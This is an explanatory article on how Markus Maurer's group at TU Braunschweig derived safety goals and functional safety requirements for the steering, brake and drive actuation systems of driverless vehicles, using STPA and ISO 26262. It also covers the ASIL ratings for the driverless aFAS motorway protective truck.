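# Safety goals and requirements for steering and braking in driverless vehicles: the work of Markus Maurer's group

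## Why removing the driver changes the safety of steering and braking

Torben Stolte, Gerrit Bagschik and Markus Maurer published *Safety Goals and Functional Safety Requirements for Actuation Systems of Automated Vehicles* at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in November 2016. They worked out what a vehicle's steering, brakes and drives must do, and what must happen when parts of them fail, if no human driver is there to step in. They worked within ISO 26262, the car industry's international standard for functional safety, or safety from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. All three belonged to the Institute of Control Engineering at the Technische Universität Braunschweig (TU Braunschweig) in Germany, and Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues (2017) name Maurer as its head.

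Some carmakers had announced highly automated vehicles for public roads by the end of the decade. The three authors thought researchers on intelligent transport systems hardly discussed what requirements such vehicles would have to meet to be safe, and they presented their results to start that discussion. Part of the funding came from aFAS, a German project developing a driverless truck to protect road works on motorway hard shoulders.

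### The driver as backup

An ordinary car already has a good deal of electronic help with steering and braking, and the safety of that help depends on the driver. In electric power steering, a motor adds to the driver's force, but a steering column still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. If the electronics detect a fault, they can shut off the motor and leave the driver to steer without assistance, as Becker, Brewer and colleagues explain in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems* (2017), a study for the US road safety agency. Because the driver can still steer, a faulty motor only has to stop without jamming the steering.

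Drivers also catch faults that no electronic monitor has flagged. *J3016* (2021), the reference document on driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, gives the example of a faulty brake caliper, the clamp that presses the brake pads against the disc. The fault makes the car pull slightly to the left whenever it brakes in stop-and-go traffic. With a driver-assistance feature switched on, the driver sees the car leaving its lane and either corrects it or turns the feature off. In a driverless car, the electronics have to detect the drift, steer against it and keep driving in a reduced mode until the car reaches a stable stop. Stolte and colleagues start from the premise that, without a human driver, electronic systems must both supervise the vehicle and correct its failures.

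How much of the driver's duty passes to the system depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a level 2 system handles both, but the driver watches the road and supervises. From level 3 upwards the system does the entire driving task while it is switched on. At level 3 a person need not watch the road but must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4 the system handles failures itself within the conditions its makers designed it for, and at level 5 it does so wherever a human could drive.

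Under the SAE scheme, a level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking the person to take over, so the steering and brakes have to work during that time without anyone's hands or feet on the controls. The scheme also expects the person to notice an evident failure, such as a burst tyre, whether or not the system sends a request. Becker and colleagues conclude that power steering that simply switches itself off cannot support a level 3 vehicle, because the person would have to take control at once. They have the same concern about level 2 when the driver has stopped paying attention, citing studies that found people struggle to stay engaged when they are only monitoring. Stolte and colleagues therefore address levels 4 and 5, and level 3 up to the moment of handover.

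### ISO 26262, step by step

Engineers wrote ISO 26262 for vehicles with drivers. In *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, Schildbach (2018) goes through the 2011 edition, which the Braunschweig authors used, and identifies where it is hard to apply to automated vehicles. In the example used here for all the steps, a car approaches a queue at a red light in the city and its brakes do not respond.

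Engineers begin by defining the *item*, the function or system they will analyse. They describe what it does for the vehicle, without choosing hardware or software. Here the item is the braking function, which slows the car on request. It must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, and its description covers its limits and its connections to neighbouring systems.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and harm means injury to people; damage to the car itself does not count. In the example the malfunction is that the brakes do nothing when they should act, and the hazard is a car that fails to slow. The engineers then carry out the *hazard analysis and risk assessment*, or HARA. They list possible malfunctions, place each in different driving situations and rate every dangerous combination on three scales:

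- *Severity* runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries.
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in that situation, whether or not anything is broken.
- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3. It measures whether an average driver, in suitable condition and with ordinary training, could avert the harm; C3 means that this is difficult or impossible.

The three ratings give the *Automotive Safety Integrity Level*, or ASIL. If none of them is zero, the engineers can add them up. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Below that, or with a zero anywhere, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Klomp, Jonasson and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in Vehicle Motion Control for Automated Driving on Public Roads*, reproduce ratings for a car with a driver, some of which appear here with their sums:

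| Malfunction and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes do not act, city | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Brakes act suddenly, highway | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Brakes drag constantly, highway | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Car will not accelerate, railway crossing | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | QM |

In the last row, a car stuck on a railway crossing is rated as needing only ordinary quality management, even though its occupants could be killed, because cars spend so little time on crossings that exposure is low. ASIL D, the highest rating, comes with a numerical target for hardware, which Schildbach gives as ten random failures in a billion hours of operation.

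Without a driver, the controllability rating generally rises to C3, since the person on board may be unable to drive. For dragging brakes on the highway, that raises the sum from 8 to 9 and the ASIL from B to C. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, likewise found that the ASIL for some hazards can depend on the degree of automation. But the ASIL for lost brakes in the city stays the same, because it is already D, the highest level, with a driver on board. For the worst failures, the ASIL therefore doesn't show most of the difference that the driver makes, and one has to look at the requirements to see it.

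The engineers derive at least one *safety goal*, a top-level requirement on the vehicle, from each dangerous combination. For the car at the red light, the goal could be that the car must brake whenever braking is required. *Functional safety requirements* then state what the system must do to meet the goal, without specifying the technology. One might be that the system detects the failure of a brake controller and provides braking by another route within a set time. Only the *technical safety requirements* specify the technology, for instance a second controller with its own power supply. The number of requirements grows quickly from one level to the next. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) derived eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements for conventional brakes in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*.

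Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the goals it serves. Engineers can lower the level for individual parts if two sufficiently independent parts can each satisfy the same requirement, which makes duplicated parts attractive. In a conventional car, they can also use a warning to the driver as a safety measure, but this doesn't work in a driverless vehicle because nobody is there to act on it.

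Schildbach observes that the standard tacitly assumes a vehicle is in a *safe state*, a mode of operation without unreasonable risk, once the faulty function has detected its fault and switched off. That assumption is reasonable for power steering with a driver at the wheel, but not for the brakes of a driverless car heading for a red light. Driverless vehicles therefore need fail-operational designs, which keep working after a failure. Schildbach expected the second edition of the standard, due in 2018, to address the problem by treating a system's availability as a safety property.

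The standard defines "unreasonable" risk as risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in a given context, so the term's meaning can vary. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023), a later paper co-authored by Maurer, notes that the industry's standards give only implicit guidance on avoiding such risk, although manufacturers of automated driving systems have to specify what risk they accept. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), also from Maurer's group, examines what regulators mean by "safety" and "risk".

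### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning failures or behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. A vehicle can also hurt people when every part works as intended, because the design was not good enough for the situation. A companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality, ISO 21448, covers these cases and misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

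Klomp and colleagues describe an automated truck following another vehicle on a straight road when it suddenly starts to rain. They put the strongest available braking at 10 metres per second squared on the dry road and 7 on the wet road. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so from 80 kilometres per hour the truck needs about 25 metres to stop in the dry and about 35 in the wet. If its software was not designed to detect the change in grip and keeps the shorter gap, the truck may hit the vehicle ahead even though its brakes work perfectly. A requirement to duplicate the brake controller would not prevent this. The 2016 derivation covers only malfunctions, so a vehicle that met all its requirements could still have this kind of accident.

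### Where the actuation system begins and ends

Stolte and colleagues analyzed only what they call the vehicle actuation system, which turns a trajectory, the vehicle's planned course over the next stretch of time, into motion. The system consists of the steering, brakes and drives, the controllers that command them, and the sensors that measure how the wheels and the vehicle are moving.

Control engineers would describe this as a loop within a loop. In the outer loop, sensors observe the surroundings, software builds a picture of the scene, and an automation controller plans the trajectory. That controller treats the whole actuation system as a single actuator. Within the actuation system, controllers in a second, faster loop compare the measured motion with the intended motion and adjust wheel torques and steering angles. At the red light, recognising the queue and deciding to stop happen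 in the outer loop, while the inner loop produces the deceleration and detects when it fails to occur.

The boundary keeps the problem manageable, but the results don't cover collisions caused by accurately following a bad trajectory. The authors assume that the incoming trajectory is sound, which ISO 26262 allows, and they acknowledge that an analysis of a complete vehicle would have to examine it as well. Klomp and colleagues divide the vehicle at nearly the same place. In their architecture, the automated-driving software sends a requested path and acceleration to the lower layer, which reports how much steering and braking it can currently deliver. If that capability drops, the software can slow the vehicle down.

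For the inner structure, the Braunschweig group worked from its own experimental car, MOBILE, which has steering, drive and an electromechanical brake at each wheel. All of them work *by wire*, meaning that electrical signals carry the commands, with no mechanical or hydraulic link as a fallback. A human drives MOBILE, but its layout suits a general analysis because simpler vehicles can be derived from it by coupling or removing parts, without changing what the controllers have to command. Coupling the two front wheels gives ordinary front-axle steering, and leaving out the front motors gives a rear-wheel-drive car.

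### What existed before 2016

Stolte and colleagues review earlier work on redundant steering and brakes and find most of the building blocks there, but that work assumed a human driver. In a 2015 dissertation at TU Braunschweig, Peter Bergmiller surveyed the safety of by-wire systems and developed a safety concept for MOBILE. The by-wire literature called for some redundancy in control units, sensors, actuators and power supply, and for fault-tolerant communication networks that deliver messages on time.

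Two other authors had come closer, with concepts for level 3. M. Hörwick's 2011 Munich dissertation required brakes that the system can control by redundant means, redundant steering actuators, and duplicated inertial sensors and motion estimation. If the steering still failed, the car was to turn by braking the wheels on one side harder. In 2015, T. Raste proposed two parallel paths, one for normal operation and the other in *hot standby*, running all the time so that it can take over when the first malfunctions. Raste also stated safety goals for steering, which amount to ensuring intended steering and preventing unintended steering. Both concepts still relied on a person as the eventual fallback.

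Andreas Reschka, a Braunschweig colleague, had considered fully automated vehicles only in general terms. Reschka required redundant sensors, actuators and power supply. Reschka also argued, as Bergmiller had, for functional redundancy, in which one kind of actuator takes over when another kind fails.

Stolte, Bagschik and Maurer found no earlier work that had systematically derived the safety goals and functional safety requirements. Raste had come closest, but the safety goals they cite from that work are partial results and concern steering. Their claim of a gap is fair for published work on driverless vehicles, though related work was under way that they could not have known about. In the United States, Becker and colleagues analysed hydraulic brakes between July 2015 and August 2016 and published the analysis two years later. However, they studied a conventional system in which a driver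 presses the pedal. Brewer and colleagues examined how such results would have to change when an automated system controls the brakes and steering. Stolte and colleagues assumed from the start that there was no driver. Like Raste, they used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards by examining control loops, and derived twenty safety goals.

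## How the safety goals and requirements were derived

Nancy Leveson developed STPA on the view that accidents come from inadequate control. The analyst starts with the commands that controllers send and works out how each could become dangerous, whereas many older techniques start with a component failure and trace its consequences. A command can become dangerous even when no component has failed, for instance when two controllers work against each other.

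In an earlier 2016 paper, Stolte, Maurer and two co-authors used STPA to examine malfunctions in actuation systems. The Rio paper took the hazard and the control diagram from that work and added the goals and requirements. Stolte and colleagues number the steps of STPA from 0 to 2.

### Step 0: one hazard and a stack of control loops

An STPA begins with the accidents to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them and a diagram of the control loops. The actuation system's main job is to follow the trajectory it receives, so the group listed only one hazard, the vehicle not following its intended trajectory. The accident that could result is a collision with another road user or a stationary object.

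At the top of the diagram, a *vehicle dynamics controller* compares the trajectory with an estimate of the car's actual motion. It sends a target angle to the steering controller and a target torque to each wheel's *rotational dynamics controller*. The wheel's controller sends target torques to a drive controller and a brake controller, and keeps the wheel from locking under braking or spinning under power. At the bottom, the steering, drive and brake controllers operate the hardware. Sensors provide feedback at every level, and each controller acts as an actuator for the one above it.

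STPA usually deals with discrete commands, such as opening a door, whereas steering and braking commands vary almost continuously. The authors therefore described the commands by function. Changing the steering angle and holding it count as two control actions, although the steering controller sends both through the same output. Anti-spin control counts as one action, although it can work through either the brake or the drive. The authors assumed the trajectory was correct and excluded it, which left ten distinct control actions.

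### Step 1: how a command becomes unsafe

Leveson gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires, or the command has no effect.
- The controller gives a command that the situation does not require.
- A command that could have been safe comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- A necessary command stops too soon or lasts too long.

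The steering controller is an example of how the authors derived safety goals from these. They listed four unsafe ways of changing the steering angle and four of holding it, then wrote a goal to rule out each one. They gave no driving situations, but a left-hand bend can illustrate all eight.

| Unsafe control action | On a left-hand bend | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Angle does not change although it must | Car goes straight on where the bend begins | SG17 |
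| Angle changes although it must not | Car swerves on the straight before the bend | SG18 |
| Angle changes too late | Car starts to turn late and runs wide | SG17 |
| Angle changes for too long | Wheels turn in too far and the car cuts the bend | SG19 |
| Angle does not hold although it must | Wheels drift from their angle halfway round | SG19 |
| Angle holds although it must change | Wheels stay straight where the bend begins | SG20 |
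| Angle holds too late | Wheels settle only after turning in too far | SG19 |
| Angle holds too long | Car keeps turning after the road straightens | SG17 |

The steering controller must change the steering angle when required (SG17) and only when required (SG18). SG19 and SG20 set the same two requirements for holding the angle.

Several of the examples describe the same event, because a steering angle that is not changing is being held. A car that goes straight on when it should turn has failed to change its steering angle and has also held it when it should not have. Any violation of SG17 therefore also violates SG20, and SG18 and SG19 coincide in the same way. The four goals reduce to two, much like Raste's pair for steering. Listing "hold" separately is still useful for a by-wire car, where a motor may have to work against the forces on the tyres to keep a wheel at its angle.

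### From 41 unsafe actions to twenty goals

Each of the other control actions likewise has two goals: the controller must perform it when required, and only when required.

| Controller | Control action | Goals | Unsafe forms listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Set a new target wheel torque | SG01, SG02 | 5 |
| Vehicle dynamics | Set a new target steering angle | SG03, SG04 | 4 |
| Wheel rotational dynamics | Change the target brake torque | SG05, SG06 | 4 |
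| Wheel rotational dynamics | Change the target drive torque | SG07, SG08 | 4 |
| Wheel rotational dynamics | Perform anti-lock control | SG09, SG10 | 4 |
| Wheel rotational dynamics | Perform anti-spin control | SG11, SG12 | 4 |
| Drive | Apply drive torque | SG13, SG14 | 4 |
| Brake | Engage the brake | SG15, SG16 | 4 |
| Steering | Change the steering angle | SG17, SG18 | 4 |
| Steering | Hold the steering angle | SG19, SG20 | 4 |

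The list of 41 unsafe actions is less complete than the paired goals derived from it. For the brakes, it includes torque that comes too late or lasts too long, but not torque that ends too soon, even though a car that releases its brakes before it has stopped at a red light is dangerous. Only wheel torque has an entry for ending too soon, which is why it has five entries. SG15 still covers the missing braking case, because it requires the controller to engage the brake when needed.

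The authors assigned wheel torque commands that last too long to SG01, setting a new target when required, but drive torque commands that last too long to SG14, applying torque only when required. They did not explain the difference, but it makes sense if a target stays in force until a new one replaces it. A target that lasts too long then means that the controller failed to send the next one, whereas drive torque that lasts too long is torque the car does not need. The entries for the brakes follow the same pattern. The choice affects how engineers rate the goals, because a dangerous case raises the rating of the goal it is assigned to.

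### Step 2: from causes to requirements

In step 2 the analyst looks for the causes of the unsafe actions. Stolte and colleagues call this the hardest part of STPA because it requires more experience and comes with less guidance. Leveson provides a reference control loop with typical causes for the controller, the sensor, the actuator and the physical process being controlled. Stolte and colleagues took fourteen of these causes and applied them to sixteen components: six groups of sensors and estimators, five physical processes and five types of controller. The results for steering are as follows.

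| Part of the loop | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Steering sensors | Missing or inadequate feedback | Recognise and compensate for it; secure the power supply |
| Steering sensors | Delay | Deliver new readings within the required cycle time and jitter |
| Steering sensors | Inaccurate measurement | Ensure sufficient accuracy |
| Steering sensors | Inadequate operation | Monitor the sensors and report their state to the controller |
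| Steering mechanism | Failed component | Use state-of-the-art design; monitor electrical and mechanical parts and report upwards |
| Steering mechanism | Change over time, such as wear | Monitor the same parts and report upwards |
| Steering mechanism | Unexpected disturbance | Recognise operation beyond the design limits and react |
| Steering mechanism | Missing input | Secure the power supply |
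| Steering controller | Inadequate algorithm | Make the algorithm robust to disturbances and model errors |
| Steering controller | Wrong process model | Use a precise, validated model whose values match the physical state |
| Steering controller | Missing or ineffective command | Secure the power supply; make the controller fail-operational; monitor it and report upwards |
| Steering as actuator | Inadequate operation | Make the steering fail-operational |
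| Steering as actuator | Delay | Run the controller within the required cycle time and jitter |

Jitter is variation in the interval between readings or commands. The process model is the controller's internal model of the steering and how it responds. If the wheels are at 5 degrees and the sensor reports 2, even a controller that works correctly will turn them too far. Preventing that requires both an accurate sensor and a way to detect when the process model no longer matches the actual state of the wheels.

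The fail-operational requirements are the most demanding. Maurer's group allows a weaker design where other actuators can provably compensate for a failure. For the vehicle dynamics and wheel controllers, the group also requires fault-tolerant control algorithms. These algorithms can adapt to damaged steering only if lower levels of the system report the damage.

The same template recurs for the drives and brakes, and the appendix contains some copying errors. Two entries for steering sensors, for example, refer to the drive. Another entry, on conflicting commands at a wheel, breaks off mid-sentence, but the main text makes clear that the brake and the drive must not work against each other.

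Monitoring covers mechanical parts as well as electronics. For example, an unusual noise from the suspension can mean that a mechanical linkage has come loose. A driver might hear the noise and have the car checked, but in a driverless vehicle an electronic system has to detect the problem and report it to the controller above. This is a functional requirement, so it doesn't specify whether the system should use a microphone or some other sensor.

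A loose linkage is a mechanical fault, so it would normally fall outside ISO 26262. Becker and colleagues therefore left the loss of mechanical steering out of their power-steering analysis. Without a driver, however, the electronics have to detect mechanical faults, and failing to detect one becomes an electronic safety problem.

### What "required" leaves open

Stolte and colleagues intend "required" to cover both whether an action is needed (logic) and when (timing). They set no numerical limits, such as a maximum delay or a minimum sensor accuracy. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) also leave numbers open but include placeholders for them. Their constraint for an aircraft's automatic brakes is that braking must start within "TBD [to be determined] seconds" of touchdown.

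The handbook also tells analysts to state the situation in which each command is unsafe, such as "during a normal takeoff" for braking, because the later steps are difficult or impossible without this information. The Braunschweig list usually describes the situation only as "although required". This keeps the goals general enough for many vehicles, but the engineers of each vehicle still have to work out when each action is required.

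A study of steer-by-wire by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, gives an idea of how much work this kind of analysis takes. For the command that turns the front wheels, the analysts considered whether the driver was not steering, steering in the same direction as the command, or steering in the opposite direction. They combined these three states with four kinds of request from other vehicle systems, which gave twelve situations. They then checked each situation against six ways the command could go wrong, for a total of 72 cases. Engineers of a driverless vehicle would need a similar breakdown, but by speed, road and planned path instead of driver input.

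Leveson's four categories don't explicitly mention a command of the wrong size or direction. On the left-hand bend, the steering controller might turn the wheels at the correct moment but by 2 degrees instead of 5, or turn them to the right. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete" and count such errors as commands that are unsafe when given. They add separate prompts for amount and direction so that analysts will look for these errors.

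Stolte and colleagues have no entries of this kind. The hazard they define, departure from the trajectory, includes the error, and their requirements for accurate sensors and a validated model would help prevent it. But none of their twenty goals clearly rules it out unless "required" also covers the amount and direction of a command.

NHTSA's analysts also carried out a hazard and operability study alongside STPA. They applied seven prompts, including "more than intended", "less than intended" and "incorrect direction", to 24 steering functions and identified 138 malfunctions, 84 of which could lead to a hazard. Their results do not transfer directly to a driverless vehicle, because the analysts assumed a competent driver, but the prompts would work equally well for one.

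Stolte and colleagues also left out the ASILs that ISO 26262 requires for safety goals, arguing that these ratings depend on what a particular vehicle does and where it drives.

They acknowledged that, without similar analyses for comparison, they found it hard to judge whether their goals and requirements were complete and appropriate. They also could not say whether the measures were sufficient or partly excessive. Raste's partial results and early work on the protective vehicle agreed with theirs to some extent. Ten years later, ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026) still offers no direct comparison, because it applies to manual driving with hands on the wheel and excludes fully automated driving.

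### An independent analysis of a whole vehicle

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) applied STPA to a level 5 vehicle project at the automotive supplier Continental. The team identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. Stolte and colleagues had one hazard and 41 unsafe control actions, but these totals are little help in judging which team was more thorough.

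The two teams counted different things. One of the 176 hazards listed by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues is that the vehicle loses steering control because it received a wrong torque value. In the Braunschweig analysis, the loss of steering would be a departure from the trajectory, and the wrong value would be a cause to be found in step 2. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues also examined the software that plans the trajectory. One of their unsafe control actions is that this software provides no valid trajectory while the car is going too fast on a highway, a case that Stolte and colleagues exclude by assumption.

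The two groups also derived their safety goals differently. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues carried out the ISO 26262 risk assessment between STPA's steps 0 and 1, so their goals concern the vehicle in a driving situation. One is that the vehicle must not lose steering control while driving on a highway. They later inverted unsafe control actions to get constraints on individual controllers, which they used to develop the more detailed safety concept. The Braunschweig group inverted unsafe control actions to get the safety goals themselves. In Abdulkhaleq and colleagues' scheme, a goal such as "the brake controller must engage the brake when required" would be a constraint on a controller rather than a safety goal.

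In the Continental analysis, a second team found STPA workable for a driverless vehicle at an early stage of design. The analysis cannot confirm that the twenty goals are complete, because its scope was much wider and it did not cover the same steering, brake and drive controllers one by one. To check completeness, a second team would have to work on the same actuation system.

### The group's own criticism of STPA

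Maurer's group later tested the method on hazards that arise without any malfunction, the subject of ISO 21448. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) analysed one such hazard, a level 4 vehicle coming too close to a pedestrian, in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They considered two cases, in which the vehicle either fails to stop for someone in its lane or leaves the lane towards someone nearby. From these they derived fourteen unsafe control actions and set aside two that involved remote human operators. The remaining twelve led to 103 scenarios. In 55 of them, something in the surroundings could trigger the hazard, such as a low sun that dazzles a sensor. The others mainly involved faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers.

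Their main objection is that STPA contributes little to finding hazards. The analyst has to list the hazards at the start, and STPA then helps to trace their causes, much as a fault tree does. This objection applies less to the 2016 derivation than to an analysis of a whole vehicle, because a system whose main job is to follow a trajectory has one obvious way to fail.

Graubohm and colleagues found that every step after the first depends on listing what the vehicle might actually do, such as failing to stop or leaving its lane. If the analysts forget one of these behaviours, they also miss the unsafe commands that would cause it. This weakness affects the derivation by Stolte and colleagues, who wrote no such list and went straight from "does not follow its trajectory" to the commands. A list would probably have included turning too little or the wrong way, which their goals don't clearly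 exclude.

Graubohm and colleagues also found the instructions for writing scenarios too vague to lead reliably to triggers in the surroundings. But they rejected another team's complaint that STPA amounts to haphazard brainstorming, because in their experience the search for causes was systematic and did not depend only on individual experts' ideas. They left open how to check adequately that an analysis had been thorough, and whether the method would scale beyond their example, in which one hazard had already produced 103 scenarios.

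## Rating the risks of a real driverless vehicle

The 2016 safety goals had no ASILs, but the aFAS project gave Maurer's group a specific vehicle to rate. The project aimed to remove the driver from the protective truck that follows road crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways to shield them from traffic. Driving this truck is dangerous. Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, name trucks crashing into it as a major cause of death among road workers.

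### The truck and its four modes

When it drives itself, the truck stays on the hard shoulder and on the acceleration and deceleration lanes that interrupt it. A UN regulation limits its speed to 10 km/h, to which the designers added a tolerance of 2 km/h. It has four operating modes:

- In *Manual Mode* a person drives it to and from the site, at up to 90 km/h.
- In *Safe Halt* it brakes to a standstill and stays there. Automated driving starts from this mode, and the truck returns to it when it leaves the limits of its design.
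- In *Follow Mode* it keeps about 90 metres behind the crew's vehicle and steers by the lane marking.
- In *Coupled Mode* it closes to about 10 metres to pass acceleration and deceleration lanes. It ignores the markings and copies the leading vehicle's motion, which it receives by radio.

The truck maker MAN led the consortium, whose other members were the suppliers ZF TRW, WABCO and Bosch Automotive Steering, two universities, the road authority of the state of Hesse and the Federal Highway Research Institute. Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, describe how the partners tested the truck on a closed track, then on a newly built motorway without traffic, and finally among other vehicles. The partners also injected faults to see whether the safety mechanisms worked. At the closing demonstration in 2018, the truck drove in live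 traffic with nobody aboard. A person in the leading vehicle could stop it by radio but could not otherwise control it.

### Six steps and two loops

Companies normally keep their hazard analyses secret. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published theirs in full in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, with a reason for almost every rating, so outsiders can check it.

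The team worked through six steps. They took the truck's functions from the item definition, asked how each could malfunction, and derived the hazards. They combined the hazards with driving scenarios, rated each combination, and wrote safety goals. They then repeated the process in one of two ways.

In the first loop, *item refinement*, the team changed what the truck was supposed to do. Originally, it was to pull out into the right-hand lane to pass a stationary obstacle. The team dropped this manoeuvre because the analysis showed how dangerous it would be in moving traffic, and the project could not develop adequate protection in the time it had. Graubohm and Maurer point out that the manoeuvre would also have made it impossible to use a simple rule that the truck must never cross the line.

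In the second loop, *safety refinement*, they kept the functions unchanged and divided the dangerous scenarios more finely, which made each goal more precise and easier to build for.

Each level follows from the sum of the three class numbers, as explained earlier, and the published analysis has examples of all of them:

| Malfunction and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
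|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck steers beyond its permitted angle | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Full braking by mistake, with a person driving in a convoy | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Truck leaves the hard shoulder, cars in the next lane | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Truck leaves the hard shoulder, trucks in the next lane | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Display shows the wrong operating mode | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | A |
| Truck does not react to a person on the hard shoulder | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | QM |

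Of the 59 rows in the analysis, 31 are rated QM, two A, 21 B, one C and four D. The team derived seventeen safety goals from them.

Two of the four D ratings concern Manual Mode, when a person is driving. The automation has access to the steering and brakes, so a fault in it could make the truck swerve or stop at 90 km/h. The team assumed that the driver behind follows at 35 metres, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and so needs about 90 metres to stop from 90 km/h. If the truck switches to Safe Halt by mistake and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 78 metres before stopping, and the driver behind stops in time. If it brakes fully, at 7 metres per second squared, it travels only 45 metres, and the two vehicles collide. The team rated the gentler braking B and full braking C, or D if the wheels also lock.

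### Capping the steering angle

The most obvious danger is that the truck drifts into fast traffic. In the early rounds, one safety goal, SG12, covered this by forbidding the truck to cross the hard shoulder markings. It was rated ASIL D, so the sensors that find the markings, the control logic and the actuators all had to meet very strict requirements.

During safety refinement, the team split the hazard into two. If the steering goes to full lock, the truck swings across every lane to the barrier on the far side, and other drivers can hardly avoid it. If the steering stays within a small angle, the truck drifts over the line at about 0.4 metres per second, taking nearly nine seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane. That gives most drivers time to brake or go round it.

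The team therefore added a goal, SG03, to prevent steering beyond the specified limit, which in Follow Mode is 3 degrees to the left. On a truck with a wheelbase of 5 metres, for example, that angle gives a turning radius of about 95 metres. Motorway bends are much gentler, so the truck can still follow the road.

SG03 now had the D rating, and SG12 fell to B for the reasons shown in the table's two B rows. A car driver can see the truck and avoid it easily, but any crash would happen at high speed. In a line of trucks, the first one hides the danger from the second, so the danger is harder to avoid, but the team expected the vehicles only to touch. The scores in each case add up to 8, which gives a B.

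This made the system much easier to build, because the sensors and the control logic now needed only ASIL B for keeping to the hard shoulder, and Nolte and colleagues judged that engineers could build the steering limit to ASIL D with manageable effort. They also show how engineers could turn SG12 into numerical requirements, with the truck keeping at least 0.28 metres from the marking and its steering control overshooting by no more than that.

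Under ISO 26262, analysts are supposed to ignore planned safety mechanisms when they rate hazards, but the B rating for SG12 assumes that the steering limit works. The team could answer that the limit is part of the truck's specification and that a separate safety goal, rated ASIL D, covers steering beyond it. That seems reasonable, but the lower rating is then valid only while the limit works.

### What low speed makes possible

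The driverless truck needs only ordinary quality management for detecting obstacles. The rating assumes that someone has stopped on the hard shoulder and is standing between their vehicle and the truck. At 10 km/h, the team expected severe but not fatal injuries. Obstacles turn up about once a week, and seldom between the truck and the crew. The person can also step aside. The team expected no injuries to people sitting in a stopped car, because its body would protect them.

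The rating depends on the person being able to move. For someone lying injured, controllability would be 3, which would raise the sum to 7 and the level to A. But that situation is rarer, and if the analysts lowered exposure by one class to reflect this, the level would return to QM. Under SG13, the truck must still detect obstacles and stop for them, but this goal has no ASIL.

Low speed also explains the main difference from the generic goals of 2016, which come in pairs, one requiring a controller to act when needed and the other forbidding it to act otherwise. For steering, the protective truck has only the second kind of goal because, as Stolte and colleagues explained in the 2016 paper, it can stop if it fails to carry out a steering command. From 10 km/h, at Safe Halt's deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes about one metre. A car at 100 km/h needs steering that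 keeps working, because it would take about 96 metres to stop at the same deceleration and on a bend would leave its lane long before then.

The braking goals cover both failure to stop and unwanted braking, but each matters in a different mode. When the truck drives itself, failure to stop is rated B and unwanted braking only QM, because a truck standing on the hard shoulder with its warning device on endangers few people. Unwanted braking is rated C or D only when a person drives at motorway speed.

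### Where the standard did not fit

Some of the difficulties were with terminology. Under ISO 26262, analysts combine a hazard with an "operational situation", which the standard defines as a scenario. Researchers on automated driving use "situation" for what one road user takes from the surroundings to decide what to do, and "scenario" for a sequence of scenes seen from outside. A hazard analysis needs the outside view, so Stolte and colleagues wrote "operational scenario" instead. They also replaced "hazardous event" with "hazardous scenario", because an event can mean either a moment or a stretch of time.

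Controllability was harder to rate because the standard's scale measures what a driver can do, and this truck has no driver. The team instead rated what other road users can do, which works on a hard shoulder because approaching drivers can see a slow truck with a warning device. They called for more objective ways to set the ratings and for an extension of SAE International's rating guide, J2980, which did not cover hard shoulders.

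For the time being, the ratings rested on expert judgement. The consortium had investigated a few aspects of exposure, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops, but the severity and controllability ratings came entirely from the experts. One pair of hazards shows how expert judgement can go wrong.

In the first, the display shows the wrong mode, the truck sets off when it should not, and it drifts into the right-hand lane. In the second, the truck switches to Manual Mode with nobody in the cab and drifts into the same lane. The analysis describes the collisions in the same words and gives the same reasons for their severity and controllability. Yet the numbers differ:

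| Cause of the drift | Traffic in the next lane | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mode on display | Trucks | 2 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Switch to Manual Mode | Trucks | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Wrong mode on display | Cars | 2 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Switch to Manual Mode | Cars | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |

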